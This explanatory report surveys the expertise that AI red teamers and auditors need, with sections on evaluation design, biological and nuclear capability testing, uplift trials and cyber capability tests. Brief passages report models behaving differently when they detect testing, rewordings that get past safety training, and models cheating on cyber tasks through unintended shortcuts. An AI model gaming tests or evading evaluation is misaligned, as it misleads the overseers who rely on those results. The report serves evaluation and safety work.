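# Specialised Expertise in AI Red Teaming and Auditing: Skills by Type of Risk, and the Case for Specialist Auditors

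## What do AI red teamers and auditors do, and where does expertise enter?

AI red teamers and auditors test AI systems for dangers. Some work for the companies that build the systems, others for outside firms, universities or governments. They may test whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, whether an AI agent can break into a computer network, or whether a program that sorts job applications marks women down. What they find depends a good deal on their expertise. A virologist who would quickly spot a dangerous answer about viruses might miss the bias in the hiring program.

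### Red teaming, evaluation and audit

Red teaming means searching a system for harmful behaviour or weaknesses by trying to bring them out. The name comes from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, divides an exercise into four steps. The organisers set up the team and its objectives, the team writes prompts and enters them into the model, someone works out which prompts led to harmful output, and the company acts on the findings. Testers can change their prompts as they go and probe any weakness they start to see.

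An evaluation is any planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Red teaming is one kind of evaluation. Another is the benchmark, a fixed list of questions that testers put to every model in the same form so that they can compare the scores.

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. Evaluations usually supply much of the evidence. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit as a formal process that includes procedures such as benchmarking or red teaming.

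A program that ranks job applicants can be tested in several ways. A red teamer might spend a day feeding it odd CVs (a five-year gap for childcare, a foreign degree, a women's chess club) to see whether it ranks them strangely. For a more systematic evaluation, a tester might run a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the ranking changes. An auditor from outside the company would calculate whatever measure of bias the rules specify and report the result. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of this sort for automated hiring tools. Bogen notes in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that such audits produce results people can compare across organisations, but are a poor way to find new forms of discrimination. A company's own exploratory red teaming is much broader in scope but much less independent. Bogen also warns that people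 use "red teaming", "evaluation" and "auditing" loosely, sometimes as synonyms, so a law can require red teaming before anyone has settled what it should achieve.

### Four places where knowledge matters

A tester's knowledge matters in choosing the threat model, designing the test, eliciting the behaviour and judging the output. Home canning, which means preserving vegetables in sealed glass jars, illustrates all four. Some home cooks will now ask a chatbot how to do it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot gives safe instructions for canning green beans.

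The tester first needs a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where AI would make a difference. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) puts this as a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In home canning, for example, someone who has never canned anything would probably think of burns and broken glass, while a food-safety specialist would think of botulism, a rare poisoning that is still fatal in about 5 per cent of cases. The bacterium that causes it does well in a sealed jar of green beans, which are low in acid, because the jar holds no oxygen. Its spores also survive boiling. According to NDSU Extension, the public-education service of North Dakota State University, destroying them takes 240 to 250°F (116 to 121°C), while water at sea level boils at about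 212°F (100°C). Only a pressure canner gets hot enough. Contaminated food can also look, smell and taste normal, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division.

The harm in this threat model is accidental. AI adds to the risk if a cook follows a recipe it invented when they would otherwise have followed a tested one. People who teach canning already worry about this. In OSU Extension's *July 2026 FCS Newsletter* (2026), a food-preservation specialist steers readers away from AI-generated recipes and towards tested sources.

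Designing the test comes next, and here the specialist knows which details change the right answer. Jar size is one. Altitude is another, because water boils at a lower temperature higher up. So the test should include a cook in a mountain town, and also a cook who doesn't mention where they live, to see whether the chatbot asks. It should include jam as well. Food Safety News' *Home canning season is here* (2026) explains that a bath of boiling water is generally enough for high-acid foods such as jams, so a chatbot that prescribes pressure canning for everything has not really understood the question. (It is at least wrong in the safe direction.)

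Other design choices don't depend on the subject being tested, such as how many times to ask each question, how many wordings to use, and what to compare the answers against. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* tested chatbots on vegetarian and vegan diets, another subject that people tend to think of as low-risk. The study put 58 set questions to five chatbots and collected 290 answers. Five raters with clinical nutrition training then scored the answers against prepared reference answers, without knowing which chatbot had produced which. The grading was carefully designed, but the study submitted each question to each chatbot only once, so its results can't show how much a chatbot's advice would vary if a second person asked the same thing.

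Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. In a safety test like this one, the tester is looking for a mistake and has to find the conversation in which it occurs. The model may well answer a plain question about green beans correctly, but real cooks complicate the question. One doesn't own a pressure canner and wants to know what else will do. Another insists that her grandmother boiled beans for three hours and nobody died. A third has read online that an oven or a dishwasher works, though NDSU Extension rules out both. Someone who has taught canning classes will already know these arguments, and someone who has tested chatbots will know to try longer conversations, other languages and web search, because each may change the answer.

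Then someone has to read the answers and judge them. Suppose the chatbot tells a cook to boil the jars for three hours, check every seal and throw away anything that smells wrong. This advice is dangerous, even though it sounds cautious to most people, because three hours of boiling gets the water no hotter than ten minutes does, and food can carry botulism without smelling wrong. Ofcom warns that human reviewers, particularly those with little experience, may miss or misjudge harmful output, and that automated classifiers make mistakes too. Professional documents are hard to judge for the same reason. In *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, Verburg-Hamlett (2026) had ChatGPT draft a supply-chain checklist, a pest-control programme and an internal audit programme for food businesses. The drafts saved time but contained enough inaccuracies to need careful expert review.

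An error in judging can undo all the work before it. If the graders mark the three-hour boil as safe, a dangerous chatbot will get a clean result even if the threat model and questions were good and the elicitation was patient.

### Domain expertise and evaluation expertise

The green-bean test requires two kinds of expertise. Domain expertise is knowledge of the field in which the harm would occur, which is food microbiology here and could be virology, network intrusion or employment law in other tests. Evaluation expertise is knowledge of how to test AI models, including test design, elicitation and statistics. Roughly, the threat model and the judging rely mostly on domain expertise, elicitation relies mostly on evaluation expertise, and test design needs a lot of both.

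One person rarely has both subject expertise and evaluation skill. Each takes years to learn, people learn them in different workplaces, and evaluation skills become outdated quickly because the models keep changing. Lacking one leads to different failures than lacking the other. A canning teacher who asks a chatbot one question and gets the right answer has learned very little about what it will tell other users. A statistician who knows nothing about canning can run ten thousand conversations, grade them all against a wrong answer key, and report, with precise figures, that a dangerous chatbot is safe.

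The split exists even in computer security, probably the field closest to AI testing. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) draws on 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about cyber red teaming, in which specialists attack an organisation's computer systems with its permission. The cyber papers covered the stages of an exercise better, but none described a team exploiting an AI component. Much security work stays confidential, so publications are an imperfect guide to what security teams can do. Still, the authors think the gap is real enough that cyber teams should take on people who know AI, and that AI teams should start looking at the ordinary software around the model.

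The usual remedy is a mixed team. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI brings in outsiders for knowledge its own staff may lack, such as regional politics, law and medicine. It is often hard for anyone else to check whether a team had the right mix. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 evaluation reports, published between 2023 and 2025, on frontier models (those at or near the highest capability available). Twelve gave some details of the testers' expertise, and only three described their background, such as a record of earlier evaluations. Rules have begun to cover evaluators' expertise. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets qualifications for them.

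### Why general-purpose models make it harder

A pressure canner can scald someone or burst. Engineers have long known about both hazards, and a product-safety laboratory can employ a few people who understand them well. Much older AI is similar, because a narrow system does one task, such as playing chess or ranking search results, and the ways it can hurt people follow from that task.

A general-purpose model has no such boundary. The chatbot that answers the question about beans can also advise a laboratory, assist a hacker and help a recruiter draw up a shortlist. Each use needs its own threat model and people who would recognise a bad answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI, which is entering many sectors at once, with technologies such as cars and aircraft, which belong to particular sectors. One of OpenAI's planning tables, reproduced by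 Ahmad and colleagues, lists natural sciences, cybersecurity, bias and fairness, and violence and self-harm as areas to test. Hardly anyone is qualified in even two of these areas, so a test team needs people from different fields.

So developers have to choose which experts to invite, and the choice differs from model to model. For GPT-4, a language model, OpenAI gave priority to areas including the natural sciences and cybersecurity. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, misleading pictures and biased depictions of people mattered more. Ahmad and colleagues say that internal staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they see the early results, and that outside experts then narrow or broaden the list. This is sensible, but if nobody inside the company thinks of botulism, nobody invites the canning teacher who would have pointed out the omission.

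### What an empty result is worth

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that who is on a red team and what instructions they receive can significantly influence the results, including which risks the exercise covers. The number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools also matter. For the effect of team composition and instructions, the report cites only one paper, *STAR* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), so the finding had rather thin support at the time.

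*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds newer evidence that instructions affect what red teaming finds. The researchers reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found wide variation in almost everything, including the testers, who ranged from lay participants to licensed professionals. They then ran a simulation in which an AI model did the attacking and only the instructions changed. Naming a different area of risk shifted the odds of drawing out harmful output by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching to a different target model (about 1.31). The simulation covered three areas of risk and involved no human testers, so the figures may not carry over to a team of people. But the paper's practical conclusion, that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms its instructions never covered, does not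 depend on the exact figures.

Bengio and colleagues write that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low. Flaws often escape detection, particularly when the red team has limited access or resources. Simply rewording a harmful request can get past a model's safety training, so a tester who tried one wording may have missed the one that works. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues judge it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way a general-purpose model could fail, because it has so many uses.

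Even in the best case, a test that finds no dangerous answers can only rule out rates above some limit. Suppose testers hold 300 separate conversations about canning and see no dangerous answer. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of 300 safe ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. The testers can therefore rule out a rate much above 1 per cent with the conventional 95 per cent confidence, but they can't rule out a lower one. If 100,000 cooks then asked the chatbot similar questions, as many as 1,000 dangerous answers would still be consistent with the test result.

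Even this calculation assumes that the graders recognised every dangerous answer and that the 300 conversations fairly represent what cooks will ask. If every simulated cook lived at sea level, for example, the calculation doesn't apply to cooks at high altitude, such as those in Denver.

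## What must testers know to judge biological, chemical and nuclear risks?

Testers cannot check a chatbot's advice about a biological weapon by following it, as a food-safety laboratory could with advice about canning. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers who ran such a study, or published its results, might break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and that the results could help an attacker. They add that governments often classify the relevant data, particularly on how states use AI.

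Testers use safer proxies and hope that these reflect the real danger. They ask the model exam questions about laboratory work, have specialists read its answers, or give people a harmless laboratory task and see whether the model helps them. Testers need knowledge of the field to judge how much a good score on any of these proxies means.

Testers also need to know whom they are worried about, because a trial with undergraduates is weak evidence of how much a model would help a professional virologist. Bengio and colleagues describe an open debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or speeds up people who are already trained.

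### Tacit knowledge

Laboratory work is full of skills that people learn at the bench and seldom write down, which biologists call tacit knowledge. Baking bread takes the same kind of skill. The recipe may be to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic, and experienced bakers know by touch when to stop, but most would struggle to write down what they feel.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: muscle memory, judgement that an expert could put into words but usually hasn't, and know-how spread across a team. The article comes from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. It also ranks skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Spotting common problems, such as contamination, takes weeks to months.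 Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years.

People often cite tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse, because an attacker without it might fail even with perfect instructions. Testers also need it to grade a model's answers. Suppose that cells in a flask have stopped growing and a chatbot offers five explanations, each using the right vocabulary and naming a cause that a textbook would confirm. A grader working from the textbook would pass all five. Someone who has grown cells for years might see at once that four of them don't fit, perhaps because those causes would also have changed the colour of the liquid.

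Novices are poor judges of their own answers too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer hard biology questions, with or without AI, and say how confident they were. When novices said they were 100 per cent confident, their accuracy averaged about 45 per cent with AI and about 35 per cent without it. This suggests that confidence is a poor substitute for expertise, though the comparison covers only novices and so can't show how much better specialists would have judged their answers.

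### The Virology Capabilities Test

Knowledge tests are the easiest proxy to repeat with each new model, but most don't stay useful for long. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, so the tests could no longer be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, was the exception among the three it compared.

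The VCT asks about laboratory methods and especially about troubleshooting, where the test-taker must work out why an experiment went wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives an AI model's results on part of the test. The writers left out explicitly hazardous material but kept "dual-use" knowledge, which could be used for medicine or a weapon. Of the 279 questions, 172 require interpreting an image.

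Zhang and colleagues explain that each question offers between four and ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. A single mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so someone guessing blindly would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024.

To interpret a model's score, testers need an expert baseline, the score human specialists get on the same questions. The virologists who set the baseline here had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. They got about 22 per cent right, even though the questions were within their fields. Zhang and colleagues report that in the original 2025 study the leading model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists within their own sub-areas.

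Newer models score much higher on the VCT. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, about 61 per cent, against 21.6 per cent for the experts. The model scored about the same on an updated version of the test that makes shortcuts harder. It was about three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the VCT, but scored lower than that model on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio's figures leave out questions that the model refused and come from a version with some safeguards switched off, so they measure what the model can do, which is more than an ordinary user would get from it.

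These scores show that the model beat specialists who were working alone and under a time limit, not that it is three times as good as a virologist. A virologist with a failed experiment would not normally be limited to half an hour and a list of statements, or be barred from asking colleagues.

The questions are also much better than those a beginner would ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts wrote them in technical language, yet people often treat the scores as a forecast of how useful a model would be to novices. A novice may not know which details to mention, or what to ask next when the first suggestion fails. Tests built from published charts and images may also miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*,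 which introduced a new benchmark in November 2026.

A low score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) would be fairly reassuring if the testers had tried hard to get the model's best performance. A high score shows that the model has knowledge that used to be hard to find outside a specialist laboratory, but not whether anyone could use that knowledge in practice.

### What biologists do in a test

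Specialists can find things that tests with an answer key miss. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand to see what dual-use knowledge it had and how readily it would answer high-risk questions. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later and delivered the final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

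This sort of review can pick up qualities that are hard to score. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, testers judged that an earlier OpenAI model gave even experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. It takes an expert to notice either. But outsiders have to trust the expert's judgement. Bengio and colleagues note that developers report biological and chemical results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them altogether, because the details are sensitive.

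A good rubric, or detailed marking scheme, should help different experts give the same work similar marks. Anthropic used a rubric in a 2025 trial, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for a task related to biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. A rubric covers only what its writers thought of, however, and a plan that scores well on paper might still fail in a laboratory.

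Bengio and colleagues describe the help that the model gave in this trial as substantial. Anthropic added stronger protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background to develop such weapons. Even so, it did not conclude that the model was dangerous. A tester needs much stronger evidence to show that a model is dangerous than to show that nobody can be sure it is safe.

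Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) warned in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that expertise in countering biological weapons might exist in only a few government bodies, which would make specialists hard to hire. Governments have since organised some testing of their own, and the EU has a consortium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

By autumn 2026 developers were also using biologists as a source of unpublished test material. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's published description of the model's safety tests. For one test, seven academics supplied 21 results from experiments that they had run in 2025 or 2026 and not yet made public, so the model could not have memorised them. The model received the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and had to estimate how likely the experiment was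 to support the hypothesis.

Twenty-one results is a small set, though. If each counted as a yes or no, a model guessing at random would get 14 or more right about 9 per cent of the time. OpenAI described the test as exploratory, which seems right.

In another exploratory test, an outside firm, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a laboratory project the model could carry out on its own. The laboratory was simulated and the organisms were harmless stand-ins. A simulation like this tests whether the model can plan and interpret results over many steps, which an exam question can't. It can't test whether a person would have the manual skill to follow the plan, and its realism depends on the ability of the biologists who built it.

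OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also lists separate tests for two levels of biological capability, "High" and "Critical". Bengio and colleagues report that a model counts as High if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Deciding which test results meet that definition is also a job for people who know what the existing pathways require.

### Trials with novices

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. It comes closest to answering the question most people have, but it is slow and expensive.

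AI helps novices a great deal on computer-based tests. Zhang and colleagues had novices take the VCT and similar tests, alternating between using several leading models and using only the internet. On the VCT, the novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, above the specialists' 22.2 per cent. Across all eight sets of tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were probably not getting the most out of them.

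The one exception was a long virology design problem, on which novices with AI did no better than those without it (53 per cent against 58 per cent, a difference that chance could explain). Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, and the researchers suspect that this removed the hardest part, which was finding the right source. A mistake in the participants' instructions also weakens the result. Another reason for caution is that only ten of the study's 57 participants answered the written and multiple-choice tests, and all ten came from non-science backgrounds.

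Unlike the work described above, a trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, involved hands-on laboratory work. It was the largest and longest trial of its kind when Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

The organisers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The organisers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some biological questions.

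All the participants had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using chatbots. After that, the staff told them what each task should achieve but not how to do it, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success in all of the middle three tasks. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

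Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three tasks. The AI group did better at keeping cells alive (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though the gap just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded at this about six days sooner. When the researchers split the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them.

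After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62 (much more likely with AI).

The trial's finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI didn't help. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

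The study's other limits could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But the AI group used models from mid-2025, and many used them poorly. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish of cells is an obvious thing to show a chatbot. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. This makes sense if much of the knowledge they lacked was tacit, since a video can show hand technique.

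*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to trace the result to problems in choosing the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which participants had to do before assembly and could do entirely on a computer. Some people had instead taken the result as proof that tacit knowledge keeps novices out. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials as having ordered correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

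By the new count, only 29 of the 56 people used an approach that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. That raises the success rate from 21 to 41 per cent, which makes the bench work look less difficult. The higher figure may slightly overstate how well novices do at the bench, because those who chose correctly were perhaps more able to begin with. Still, it shows that bad advice from the models was a large part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think future trials could find more uplift.

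The reanalysis also illustrates what domain expertise adds to a test. The original score was based on whether the right materials were on the order form. To find the error, someone had to read the notebooks and recognise that what people then did with the materials could never have worked.

Jia and colleagues argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on lab inexperience as a defence, since novices can learn the basic skills in weeks. The Active Site trial supports part of this. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to keep cells alive, far more than the organisers had expected. But only nine of the 153 participants got through the harder steps and finished the main sequence. Better advice would presumably have helped some of the others get further. A trial with 2025 models can't show how many, and its headline result is a poor basis for reassurance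 about the models of late 2026.

### Chemical and nuclear risks

Bengio and colleagues say that evaluations of chemical risks lag behind those of biological ones, and this report has no evidence on chemical risks comparable to that from the VCT or the Active Site trial. Testers shouldn't assume that the biological results carry over. A virologist is no better than any other non-chemist at judging whether a chemist could make a model's answer work.

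Testing for nuclear risks is difficult for a different reason, because the people who know the answers may not be allowed to share them. Textbooks cover plenty of nuclear physics, but governments keep important knowledge about weapons secret. A company's own staff could therefore read a dangerous answer without recognising it, and they couldn't write a reliable answer key.

Anthropic dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists began red teaming one of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Sonnet, in a top-secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in such an environment before.

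The two organisations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the agency couldn't share classified information and the company had to protect its users' data, so they used invented conversations. The NNSA provided example prompts, and Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from them.

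According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the agency drew up the list of warning signs behind the classifier and checked its verdicts on more than 300 test prompts. The specialists could therefore correct the classifier without revealing every secret behind their corrections.

The classifier was 96 per cent accurate in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). On 300 prompts, that would mean about 12 wrong verdicts. An overall accuracy figure counts all errors equally, but flagging a student's reactor homework is a nuisance, while missing someone who is trying to build a weapon could be a disaster. Invented prompts may also be easier to classify than real conversations, in which people wander off the subject or hide what they want. An outside auditor without a security clearance could check the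 arithmetic, but would have to trust the NNSA on whether the warning signs were the right ones.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported biology capabilities well above human expert baselines and strong chemistry capabilities. xAI did not evaluate the model's radiological or nuclear capabilities, citing the strong existing controls on the spread of such weapons. Those controls are a reason to think the overall risk is low, but they are not evidence about the model's capabilities in these areas.

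## What must testers know to judge cyber risks?

People use "red teaming" both for testing whether an AI system can be attacked and for testing whether it can help someone attack other systems. Suppose a bakery chain puts a chatbot on its website to take cake orders. One tester might check whether a stranger could get the chatbot to reveal other customers' addresses. Another, working for the company that built the underlying model, might check whether the model could help a criminal break into the bakery's payroll system.

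Security testing checks whether someone could attack an AI product, while capability testing measures how far a model can help with cyberattacks or carry them out alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, lists its cyber capability tests separately from its Red Team's work on safeguards. Ghanem, who worked on the institute's cyber evaluations, explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that his team avoided the term "red teaming" because it had become too ambiguous.

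### Why a good hacker may be a poor capability tester

Security testing suits penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. They also need to know how AI components fail.

Capability testing requires skills that a penetration tester may never have used. A penetration tester receives a target and looks for a way in, while a capability tester has to build the target, run a model against it and interpret the result. One break-in is often enough for a penetration tester's report, but a capability tester wants to know how often the model gets in, what each attempt costs, and how this compares with an older model or a person. If the model fails, the tester has to work out whether the task was too hard for it, or whether it ran out of time or lacked a tool.

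A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen shows why testers need to know how to build a harness, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through a long task. The firm tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished at first, but a cheap harness then closed the gap between it and the other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk. An excellent penetration tester who had never built a harness could easily have reported only the original ranking.

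The two jobs also treat safeguards differently. A security tester leaves a product's safeguards on because they are part of what is being tested, while a capability tester usually wants them off to see what the model could do if they failed. Results from one kind of test are therefore poor evidence about what the other is meant to measure.

### Puzzles, simulated networks and real software

The simplest capability test is a capture-the-flag puzzle. The designer hides a string of text, the flag, on a server with a deliberate weakness, and the player has to exploit the weakness to find it. People play these puzzles competitively, so public ones come with data on how long humans took. They also come with published solutions, which may be in a model's training data. Ghanem says AISI commissioned its own puzzles before it adapted any public ones, because it knew better than the competition organisers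 which risks it wanted to model.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. The model has to find its way around, connect many steps and recover from dead ends, much as it would on a real company's network.

Other tests use software that people run. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges it built around current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model receives a security objective, and the challenges contain no planted flaws. The narrower ExploitBench gives the model a flaw and measures whether it can develop a working attack from it, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

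Cyber testers have a big advantage over biologists because they can let the model carry out an attack on a network built for the purpose, called a range, and a computer can often check whether it worked. On a range, a program can check whether the model gained the access the task required. In a puzzle where the model must find a hidden string, a program compares the model's answer with that string. No expert has to read each answer, as a virologist might, so a team can run hundreds of attempts in the few days of access it may get before a model's release.

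Designing the task still takes an expert, because the program checks only what the designer set it to check. On a plain flag puzzle, a model that nearly succeeds scores zero, the same as one that never got started. Designers can add checkpoints, but they have to know which steps represent progress. Some outputs are also hard to mark automatically. In early 2025, Ghanem said that human graders were still the fastest way to get a useful signal about malicious code.

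A model can also get the right answer by cheating. If it gets the flag through a shortcut the designer overlooked, the string still matches and the program records a success. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone, perhaps with another AI model's help, therefore has to read the record of what the model did and decide whether it showed the skill the task was meant to measure.

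### Do puzzles measure real offensive ability?

Solving capture-the-flag puzzles is some evidence that an AI model can carry out real cyberattacks, but how strong that evidence is depends on how realistic the puzzles are. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, suggests that reviewers check whether such puzzles test real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving.

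Ghanem thought that the puzzles of early 2025 left out a lot. Most ran on Linux servers, though an attacker in an office network would also meet Windows. They had a handful of machines, all visible to one another, and hardly any false trails. Real attacks involve long stretches of dull searching, which doesn't suit a competition but may be where people and models differ most. The puzzles also rarely modelled the monitoring that defenders use to catch intruders, and Ghanem would probably have wanted to check first whether a model could avoid it.

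All this suggests that puzzles exaggerate a model's ability, but they can also understate the danger. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, points out that real attacks are much simpler than most of these puzzles, because criminals want easy money. A model that fails every hard puzzle could still write a convincing email to the bakery's accountant. Ghanem's team did little work on this kind of fraud by 2025 because it considered the evidence for it already good.

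Irregular's results suggest that only part of the objection still holds. In its 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, against 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the people responsible. Skill at artificial puzzles alone would not explain these discoveries. However, the testers had switched off a layer of protection for one of the attacks, on part of a web browser, so it would have needed a further step in ordinary use.

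A model can do well at other attack skills but much less well at avoiding detection. On Irregular's shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 per cent in evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Many puzzles and ranges don't test evasion at all, and a single average across the tasks would have hidden how little it had improved.

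The same evaluation also shows how hard it is to predict what a model will find difficult. Irregular had grouped the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Some of this may be chance, but it may also be that people who know what human attackers find hard are only moderately good at guessing what models find hard. A designer who relied on the difficulty labels could conclude that a model was far from a dangerous level when it was already close.

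Irregular also ran ten longer scenarios, each a complete multi-stage attack. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Which figure matters more depends on the threat model. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, but the average matters more if defenders will catch the attacker after a failed attempt.

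### Measuring difficulty in human time

AISI describes the difficulty of each task in its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks, by how long it would take a person. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

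In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, a rate that multiplies the horizon by nearly 6 in a year.

Progress soon outpaced even the faster trend, under which going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of the suite's longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish one task that AISI thought could take an expert about 12 hours.

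For these scores, AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it could compare new results with old ones. The limit meant that the scores understated what the models could do, but without it, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. A test designer has to choose between comparable scores and realistic ones, or run both kinds of test.

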